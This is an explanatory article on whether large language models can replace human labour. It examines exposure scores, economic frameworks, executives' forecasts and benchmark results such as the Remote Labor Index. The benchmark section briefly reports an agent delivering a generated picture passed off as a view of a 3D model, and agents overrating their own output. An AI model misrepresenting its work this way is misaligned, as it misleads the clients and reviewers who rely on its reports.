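# Can Large Language Models Replace Human Labour? Tasks, Jobs and the Evidence So Far

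## What would it mean for AI to replace human labour?

Large language models (LLMs) are artificial intelligence systems that produce text, computer code and commands. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used them for a growing share of office work. Economists, AI companies and governments disagree about whether the technology will mostly help workers or mostly replace them. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "replace", which people apply to a program that drafts one letter, a firm that stops hiring clerks, and an economy that no longer needs human workers.

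### Models, chatbots and agents

Developers build an LLM by training a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) on vast amounts of text, and often images. The network learns to predict what comes next in the text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using worked examples and ratings of its answers. Well-known LLMs include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini.

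A chatbot is an LLM that answers a person's messages one at a time. An accountant might paste in a client's figures, ask for a covering letter, and then decide what to do with it. An agent is an LLM that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. A layer of software called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a command, for instance to open a ledger. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the work is finished or the agent reaches some limit. Such an agent could find the overdue invoices, write the reminders, send them and record that it had done so, without anyone intervening between steps.

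Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which carried the best-known forecast of job losses, defined an agent in its simplest form as "AI that can do the work of humans". An agent can act, but this definition also assumes that it can do human work. Only testing can show whether it acts well enough to replace an employee.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one activity within a job, such as reconciling an account or drafting a letter. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to handle. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as "accountants and auditors". The distinction matters because tests of AI mostly measure performance on tasks, employers hire people into jobs, and official statistics count workers by occupation.

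The claim that AI can replace human labour can mean three different things. The weakest version is that AI can do a task as well as a competent person when given the inputs. A stronger version is that AI can hold a job, so that an employer could remove the worker and everything that worker was responsible for would still get done, including duties missing from the job description. The strongest is that AI can do nearly all paid work, so that if people lost one job, machines could do any other job they might move to just as well and as cheaply.

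Accounting shows how AI can do the tasks in a job without replacing the person who holds it. Much of the work is filling in spreadsheets, which looks easy to automate. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, recalls that in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% growth in their employment through 2034. It expects a separate occupation, "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks", to shrink by 6% over the same decade. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers. Accountants also apply tax law to particular clients, sign the audits that banks and the securities regulator rely on, and carry the legal liability if an audit is wrong. An LLM can draft the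 tax advice, but it cannot sign the audit or take legal responsibility for it.

Workers can lose their jobs even when AI cannot do all of any one job. Suppose ten accountants share a firm's work and AI takes over half of each accountant's tasks. If the firm gains no new clients, it needs only five accountants, and the other five lose their jobs. Economists therefore distinguish automation, in which AI does the work in place of a person, from augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the work. They then ask how each affects the number of people a firm wants to employ.

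Economic theory gives the claim about nearly all paid work a precise form. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) introduces it by asking whether anyone would miss us if we did not go to work. While some necessary tasks still require people, labour is a bottleneck. One more worker in a group then adds αY/l to output, where Y is total output, l is the amount of labour the group supplies and α is the share of bottleneck tasks that fall to it. As computing power makes Y grow, the value of that worker grows in proportion. Once computers can do every task, α falls to zero and human work simply adds to what computers produce. An hour of it is then worth only the computing resources it saves, and that amount stays fixed while the economy grows. People could still work, but output would hardly depend on whether they did.

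### Exposure scores

Most estimates of how much of the labour market AI could affect start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes several hundred occupations and lists the tasks in each. Researchers rate an occupation's tasks or the abilities it requires, then combine the ratings into an exposure score, which measures how much of the occupation's work the technology could do or speed up.

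Before LLMs existed, Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations could be automated. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on their O*NET descriptions. They then picked nine O*NET measures of things they believed were hard for machines, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from these measures, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They found that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a high probability of automation. This was an estimate of what would become technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, though newspapers often treated it as a prediction of job losses.

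*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, applied the exercise to individual tasks and became the standard reference for LLMs. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 classified tasks by whether access to an LLM would cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. A task could be exposed directly, exposed only if someone built further software around the model, or not exposed. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, 8 exposed directly and 6 exposed with extra software, scores 40% on the measure that counts only direct exposure, 70% on the one that counts both kinds, and 55% on the one that gives software-dependent tasks half weight. The paper estimated that LLMs could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%.

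The test measures time saved. A tool that halves the time a task takes still leaves a person to do the other half, so a high score is consistent with both augmentation and automation. The ratings also don't cover how often the model makes mistakes, what it costs to catch them, whether the law requires a licensed human, or whether any firm has bought the software.

The scores also don't show how exposure is distributed within a job. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls them a useful map of where the technology could apply. But he points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two occupations with the same average exposure can look quite different if it is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole job in the other. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the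 exceptions and client conversations remain, fewer people qualify for the role, and wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most demanding part of a job instead, more people can do what is left, and wages can fall while employment rises. Gans adds that firms change which tasks make up a job after automation, whereas the scores treat the tasks as fixed.

Autor's slides make the same point with two examples. In ride-hailing, technology removed the need for expertise but not for drivers, whereas in accounting it removed supporting tasks and left the expert work in place. He writes that exposure is "not a sufficient statistic" for either outcome, meaning that an economist cannot predict from the score alone which one to expect. Frey and Osborne's estimates support this. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation and accountants 94%, yet official projections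 now show one occupation growing and the other shrinking.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, used the same task lists in July 2026 when he wrote that no job in O*NET has all of its tasks handled by Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, treats this as part of the reason that mass job loss has not happened. McCrory's finding is evidence against the idea that AI already does whole jobs, but it is weaker evidence about headcount, because the firm with ten accountants could cut its staff long before AI could do every task on the list.

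### Displacement and reinstatement

Even a perfect exposure score would describe only the tasks that exist today. To study how those tasks change, most economists use a framework built by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose 2019 paper is Gans's starting point. The framework treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, meaning machines and software. Technology can allow capital to take over tasks people used to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, which they call the reinstatement effect. In a hospital where AI reads the scans, for example, somebody may have to monitor the AI, and that could become a specialist's job.

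Automation also has a productivity effect. It makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and demand for the remaining human tasks rises. Whether labour gains or loses depends on the sizes of the displacement, reinstatement and productivity effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and reinstatement roughly cancelled out in the United States in the four decades after 1947, and that since the late 1980s displacement has been faster and reinstatement slower.

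Many economists are reassured that new work has so far kept appearing. But reinstatement depends on people having an advantage in the new tasks. If AI could learn each new task as soon as it arose, machines would do those tasks too. Much of the dispute about the long run is about whether AI will be able to do this.

### The forecasts and their revisions

The forecast that shaped the public debate came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. He said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. This is a claim about jobs, limited to entry-level ones, and he presented it as a possibility. Axios reported that Amodei and others expected employers first to stop opening new positions, then to stop filling vacancies, and then to replace existing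 staff with agents. In January 2026 Amodei went further in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which comes close to the claim about nearly all paid work.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in an interview with the Financial Times in February 2026. He expected human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. Many people took this as a forecast about jobs, and the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, referred to all white-collar work being automated. Suleyman objected to that reading in June. Windows Central's *Microsoft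 AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* quotes him as saying "I said 'tasks'" and "that does not mean jobs". The correction is fair to his original wording, and it makes the forecast much less alarming.

By then Amodei had changed his emphasis as well. On 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic event for the finance industry in New York, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects this to the Jevons paradox, which Amodei invoked on stage. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

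The effect on employment also depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, the same number of people keep their jobs only if customers want ten times the output. If demand triples, three workers in ten are enough. Amodei also cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining an economy this way could bring "big disruption".

On 26 May 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by now, and was "delighted to be wrong". He based his view mainly on his own experience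 of letting an AI answer his messages. He found that people cared about dealing with him, and went back to answering some of them himself. He cited no employment figures, and said that a jobs apocalypse "still may" come.

Altman changed his position less than the headlines implied. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his prediction from a year earlier that many jobs would disappear but people would keep finding new things to do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, he had expected a large displacement effect followed by reinstatement, and he mainly revised the size and timing of the displacement.

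Anthropic did not retreat as far. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that, in the same week as Altman's remarks, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI will displace labour "at very large scale". In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite every effort to avoid it. He added that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. Anthropic's companion framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommended government responses for unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10%, and at an unprecedented level. A month later, McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

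The people making these statements have a great deal of money at stake. Rogelberg notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders softened their tone, and Lichtenberg suggests the political damage from talking about a bloodbath as a possible motive. Critics had also dismissed the original warnings as advertising for a powerful product. Motives are little help in judging the forecasts, but the forecasts can be checked when their time runs out, in August 2027 for Suleyman's 18 months and May 2030 for Amodei's five years.

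## How much paid work can AI finish without help?

Researchers test what AI can do today by giving it the kind of work people are paid for, letting it finish alone, and checking whether the result is good enough to use. The four measures that come up most often are the Remote Labor Index, a survey of text tasks by the research group MIT FutureTech, OpenAI's GDPval, and the "time horizons" of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Their results differ widely. In autumn 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. In the MIT survey, on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, experienced workers judged more than 70% of the best models' answers usable without changes.

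### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a set of 240 freelance projects, most of them real jobs that clients bought from human professionals. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, published it in October 2025. To choose the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that a standard test could not handle because the work needs a physical presence, a team or conversation with the client, or because its results take time to appear, as with improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little, and most legal work, because the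 files contained personal information.

The researchers then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of checking. These cover 23 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the client's input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very large.

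Leaving out writing lowers scores on the RLI because AI does it well, but leaving out teamwork and client contact may raise them because AI may do that work badly. The RLI therefore doesn't estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI scoring 100% might still do worse than people on the kinds of work the RLI excludes.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three human judges independently compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges assess the work as a whole instead of using a checklist, because in early trials a design could meet every requirement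 and still look amateurish. If the professional's version has small flaws, they forgive similar ones in the AI's.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed one project in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the judgments were reliable. They re-examined every AI deliverable that the judges had passed. Two of them also reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that the judges had rejected. However, the judges knew which version came from the AI, which could have counted against it in close cases.

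In one project, a client supplied a photo and specifications for an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) centre stone, and asked for the same ring with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The client wanted an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, shows the attempt by Anthropic's model Fable 5. The ring looked much better than earlier AI attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded design that a professional would not have delivered. The Center concluded that a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

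The failures at launch had been much more basic. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

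### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six of 240). Nine months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 projects). Early reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave its score as 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

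The record lasted a few months. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 41.3% at its high-effort setting. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) attributes two of the other scores in Anthropic's comparison to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

| Published | Model or agent | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
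| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of the gain came from better scaffolds and bigger budgets. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and they spent only $2.34 on average. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours to run. It gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one.

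The Center also added a worker-critic loop. One agent does the work, and another opens the files and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. Agents tend to overrate their own output, and the Center found that a separate critic improved the results.

The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the set-up, because the Center didn't report running an older model in the new set-up. At launch, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated the screen with a mouse and keyboard, so changing the scaffold doubled its score, though the difference was only two projects. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same scaffold, and Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but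 it also costs more for each piece of text it processes, so the extra money did not pay for three times as much work. Better models probably explain a large part of the rise. The split matters little to an employer, who would buy the model and the scaffold together, but it matters more for forecasts, because a move from a one-hour session to a 24-hour one is hard to repeat every year.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge to see whether it could do the job instead. This agent opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the agent's pass threshold on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human figure of 3.3%. On newer models, its pass rates were far too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the human judges' 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times their 8.33%.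 It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can track relative progress.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open a 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, and current agents are worst at operating such programs. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly a view of its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual model was a misshapen, untextured block, as anyone who opened it would have noticed. The new set-up may have made the AI judge's errors worse. If an agent revises its work until an AI critic approves it, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that an AI misses.

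### What an accepted project costs

A buyer pays for AI's failed attempts as well as its successes, so a success rate alone doesn't show whether AI is cheaper than a freelancer. Suppose a buyer gave Fable 5 a thousand projects like those on the RLI and spent the full $150 on each. The buyer would spend $150,000 and get 158 acceptable projects, at about $950 each. By this arithmetic the freelancer is cheaper, because the human professionals charged $632.60 on average, and half of them charged $200 or less.

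But $150 is a ceiling, which the Center set high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. At launch, when the success rate was 2.5%, an accepted project would have cost $1,200 if every attempt had reached the $30 limit, but about $94 at the $2.34 that agents actually spent on average. Fable 5 would break even with humans if it spent an average of $100 per attempted project, since $100 ÷ 0.158 is about the average human price.

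However, comparing the AI's cost with the average human price may make the AI look cheaper than it is. Manus's six successful projects at launch were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average for the whole set. If Fable 5 also succeeds mainly on cheaper projects, it would have to cost about $45 per attempt, not $100, to match the price of the freelancers it replaced.

A buyer who knew that AI was good at sound effects and bad at jewellery could send it only the sound effects. If half of those projects succeeded, the cost per success, at the full $150 per attempt, would fall to $300. The RLI's own measure of savings, autoflation, goes further by counting the AI's cost only on projects where it succeeds. That would fit a buyer who knows in advance which projects will work. Real buyers also pay for some failures and for someone's time to check the output.

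Higher success rates quickly make AI more competitive with humans on price. At the same $150 limit, a model that succeeded on 41.3% of projects would cost about $363 per accepted project, well below the average human price but above the median.

METR has tried to measure the same trade-off directly. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which AI agents cost more than people working on the same problem. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project to train a language model as fast as possible, where people have found speedups of about 1% at an estimated $2,500 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress with up to $10,000 of computing. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5%, and their expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, so they were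 cheaper than people only for modest gains.

### Does AI fail when the work takes longer?

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks and then test how often the model completes them. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR applied this method to 170 research and software-engineering tasks that take people between a few seconds and several hours. They found that the horizon was doubling every four to seven months.

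Time horizons appeal to forecasters because they express AI progress in a unit anyone can understand. If models can do an hour's work today and the horizon doubles twice a year, they should manage a 40-hour week in under three years. But the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

That assumption fails on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that success rates stayed flat, or rose slightly, as projects got longer. The reason seems to be that the projects come from such different fields that the kind of work matters more than its length. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but current agents can't do either. Yet agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Within a single field, longer projects may well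 be harder. The evidence for a flat or rising trend is also limited, because Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects and professionals reported their hours for only 84% of the set. A slight decline in success on longer projects would therefore be hard to detect.

### The MIT survey of text tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech also found a weak link between task length and success, using much more data. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they took task descriptions from the O*NET database and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that an LLM could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these into about 12,000 specific written assignments, each containing all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each assignment, and people with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings in total.

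The raters imagined how a manager would react to each answer and scored it from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 meant that someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and a score of 4 to 6 meant that the answer was useful after editing. A 7 meant that the answer was "minimally sufficient", which meant it met the basic requirements and the manager could use it without changes. An 8 matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 was better than that. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

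Mertens and colleagues then estimated how success depends on the length of the task, using the formula

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(human time).

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5. The coefficient β is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a task takes ten times as long. In the MIT data β is −0.27, so a task ten times as long has odds about a quarter lower, and a 60% success rate falls to about 53%. For METR's software tasks β is −1.08, so the odds fall by about two-thirds, and a 60% success rate falls to about 34%.

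These slopes imply different kinds of progress, which gave the paper its title. If success drops steeply with task length, a better model can suddenly do a range of tasks that earlier models almost always failed, like a crashing wave. Workers who do those tasks would get little warning. If the slope is shallow, a better model does somewhat better on everything, like a rising tide. The MIT data fit the rising tide, because success rose by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks when newer models replaced older ones.

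METR's slope is four times as steep as the MIT slope, and the most likely explanation is that the tasks are of different kinds. A program has to work, and one wrong step near the beginning can ruin everything that follows, whereas a long memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Mertens and colleagues considered two other explanations. Removing METR's very short tasks changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in raters' estimates of how long tasks take would make the MIT slope look too shallow, but the typical error would have had to be more than fivefold to explain the gap.

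The slope also affects how fast progress appears. When it is shallow, even a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. In the MIT data this length doubles every 2.7 months, which seems faster than METR's result, but with a slope as steep as METR's, the same yearly improvement in the odds of success would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. For the best models, it rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between spring 2024 and autumn 2025.

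If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete most of these tasks to the minimal standard 88% to 97% of the time. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work. In the first version of the paper, released in March 2026, they used about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% by 2029 at the minimal standard. They regard both projections as fast scenarios, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. On the other hand, the survey covers models only up to autumn 2025, so it leaves out those that set the RLI records in 2026.

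Even an 88% success rate means that one answer in eight is unusable without changes, and someone has to work out which one. The best models in the survey could reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. The assignments were also easier to hand over than most real work, because the prompt contained everything the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and nobody had to find a missing file or call a colleague. Mertens and colleagues say that they measured what models can do, not what firms could easily automate.

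### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, falls between the MIT survey and the RLI. Like the RLI, it compares a model's output with a human professional's work on the same task, and it covers tasks from 44 US occupations. Most of the tasks involve software, research or writing, and on average they take people less than half as long as RLI projects. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as already close to human level on GDPval, while the best agent on their own index, the RLI, scored 2.5%.

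Industry experts grade the work in GDPval. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which came much closer to human judgement than the Center for AI Safety's did. It agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another, but OpenAI still does not consider it a full substitute for them. OpenAI's grader may have performed better because a written report is easier for an AI to check than a 3D model.

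Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, concentrates on fields where the most advanced models should be worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on it in November 2026. GDPx is a reasonable way to track the best models, but it is less useful for judging whether AI can replace labour, because it leaves out fields such as government and property, which employ far more people than chip design does.

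### Why the measures disagree

| | What the AI receives | What it has to produce | What counts as success | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | A whole project, often visual and in several files | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | Three trained judges |
| MIT FutureTech | A prompt with all the information included | Up to 700 words of text | A manager would use it without edits | People with experience of the job |
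| GDPval | A task from one of 44 occupations | Mostly documents, research and software | It compares well with a professional's work | Industry experts |
| METR time horizons | A research or software task | A working program or correct answer | The model succeeds half the time | Mostly a check against a definite answer |

The success rate depends heavily on the quality standard, even for the same set of answers. The MIT raters judged 60% of the answers usable and 27% better than an average worker's. An RLI project has to match the work of a professional whom a client chose and paid, so its standard is closer to the upper end of the MIT scale.

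Projects with many parts are also harder to pass than single tasks. One client on the RLI wanted three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, a set of technical plans and a clean redrawing of an old floor plan. If an agent had an independent 70% chance of getting each of five parts right, it would get all five right only 17% of the time. An AI could therefore do well on the MIT survey and badly on the RLI even if it were equally good at the individual tasks in both.

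The kind of output also affects the results. Models learn mainly from text, but many RLI projects require video, sound or 3D objects. To find mistakes in these, an agent has to watch the video, listen to the sound or rotate the object in a specialised program. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work in this way. An employer whose staff mostly write can expect results closer to those of GDPval or the MIT survey, while the RLI is more relevant to an architecture practice or animation studio.

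None of these tests measures how well AI works in a particular workplace, with its own files and standards. The research group Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade. Epoch then assembled a larger set of its regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

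## Why can a model that solves hard problems still make a poor employee?

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, long a central open question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. A month earlier, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Yet Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, fails most of the index's freelance projects.

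A conjecture suits an AI system because its statement contains the whole task. The system doesn't need to know who asked for the proof or what they disliked about the last one. The answer can also be checked. OpenAI released a version of the Unique Games proof for Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. With a check like that, a developer can run thousands of agents and keep only the attempt that succeeds. Such checks also help in training, because reinforcement learning (RL) has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

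Commissioned work usually lacks both features. The client who wanted a new engagement ring could not list everything that makes a ring look professional, and no simple program can decide whether the prongs are too crude. Even the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient. A client also won't look through 10,000 rings to find a good one. An employee's work is often even harder to specify. A manager who asks for "the usual report" relies on the employee knowing who reads it, which figures those readers distrust and what went wrong last time.

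The same contrast appears within software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that need few new ideas and are easy and cheap to check.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

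A lack of easy checks helps explain why a model does a job badly on its first day, but not why it is no better after six months. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews about AI, put this failure to improve at the centre of the debate in a June 2025 post (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to promote and help write essays. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit an LLM, but he rated the results five out of ten.

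Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and only secondarily because of their raw intelligence. His video editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked and thinking about how to work better, without anyone designing a training course for each part of their job. An LLM may start at a higher level than the average person, but its user cannot give it general feedback that lasts. The user can rewrite the instructions, but Patel found that this produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his staff.

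Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with an LLM, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. After that, its suggestions became good. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended, and its work on the next essay started out just as bad. Models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience and feedback after a model goes into use.

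Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the teacher's notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. No student will succeed, however good the notes become. Playing an instrument depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, and Patel thinks much office work depends on it too.

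From this he concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was responding to Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who had said on the podcast that existing methods would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Patel agreed that AI could do many of the tasks to some standard, but not that it could work as an employee. He did not derive the 25% from data on occupations, so it is best read as a measure of his confidence.

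Patel also gave two dates at which he would take an even bet. By 2028, he thought, AI would be able to do a small firm's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. By 2032, it would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person would, in any white-collar role. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would. He expected this to have an enormous effect, because copies of the same model could pool what they learned in every job.

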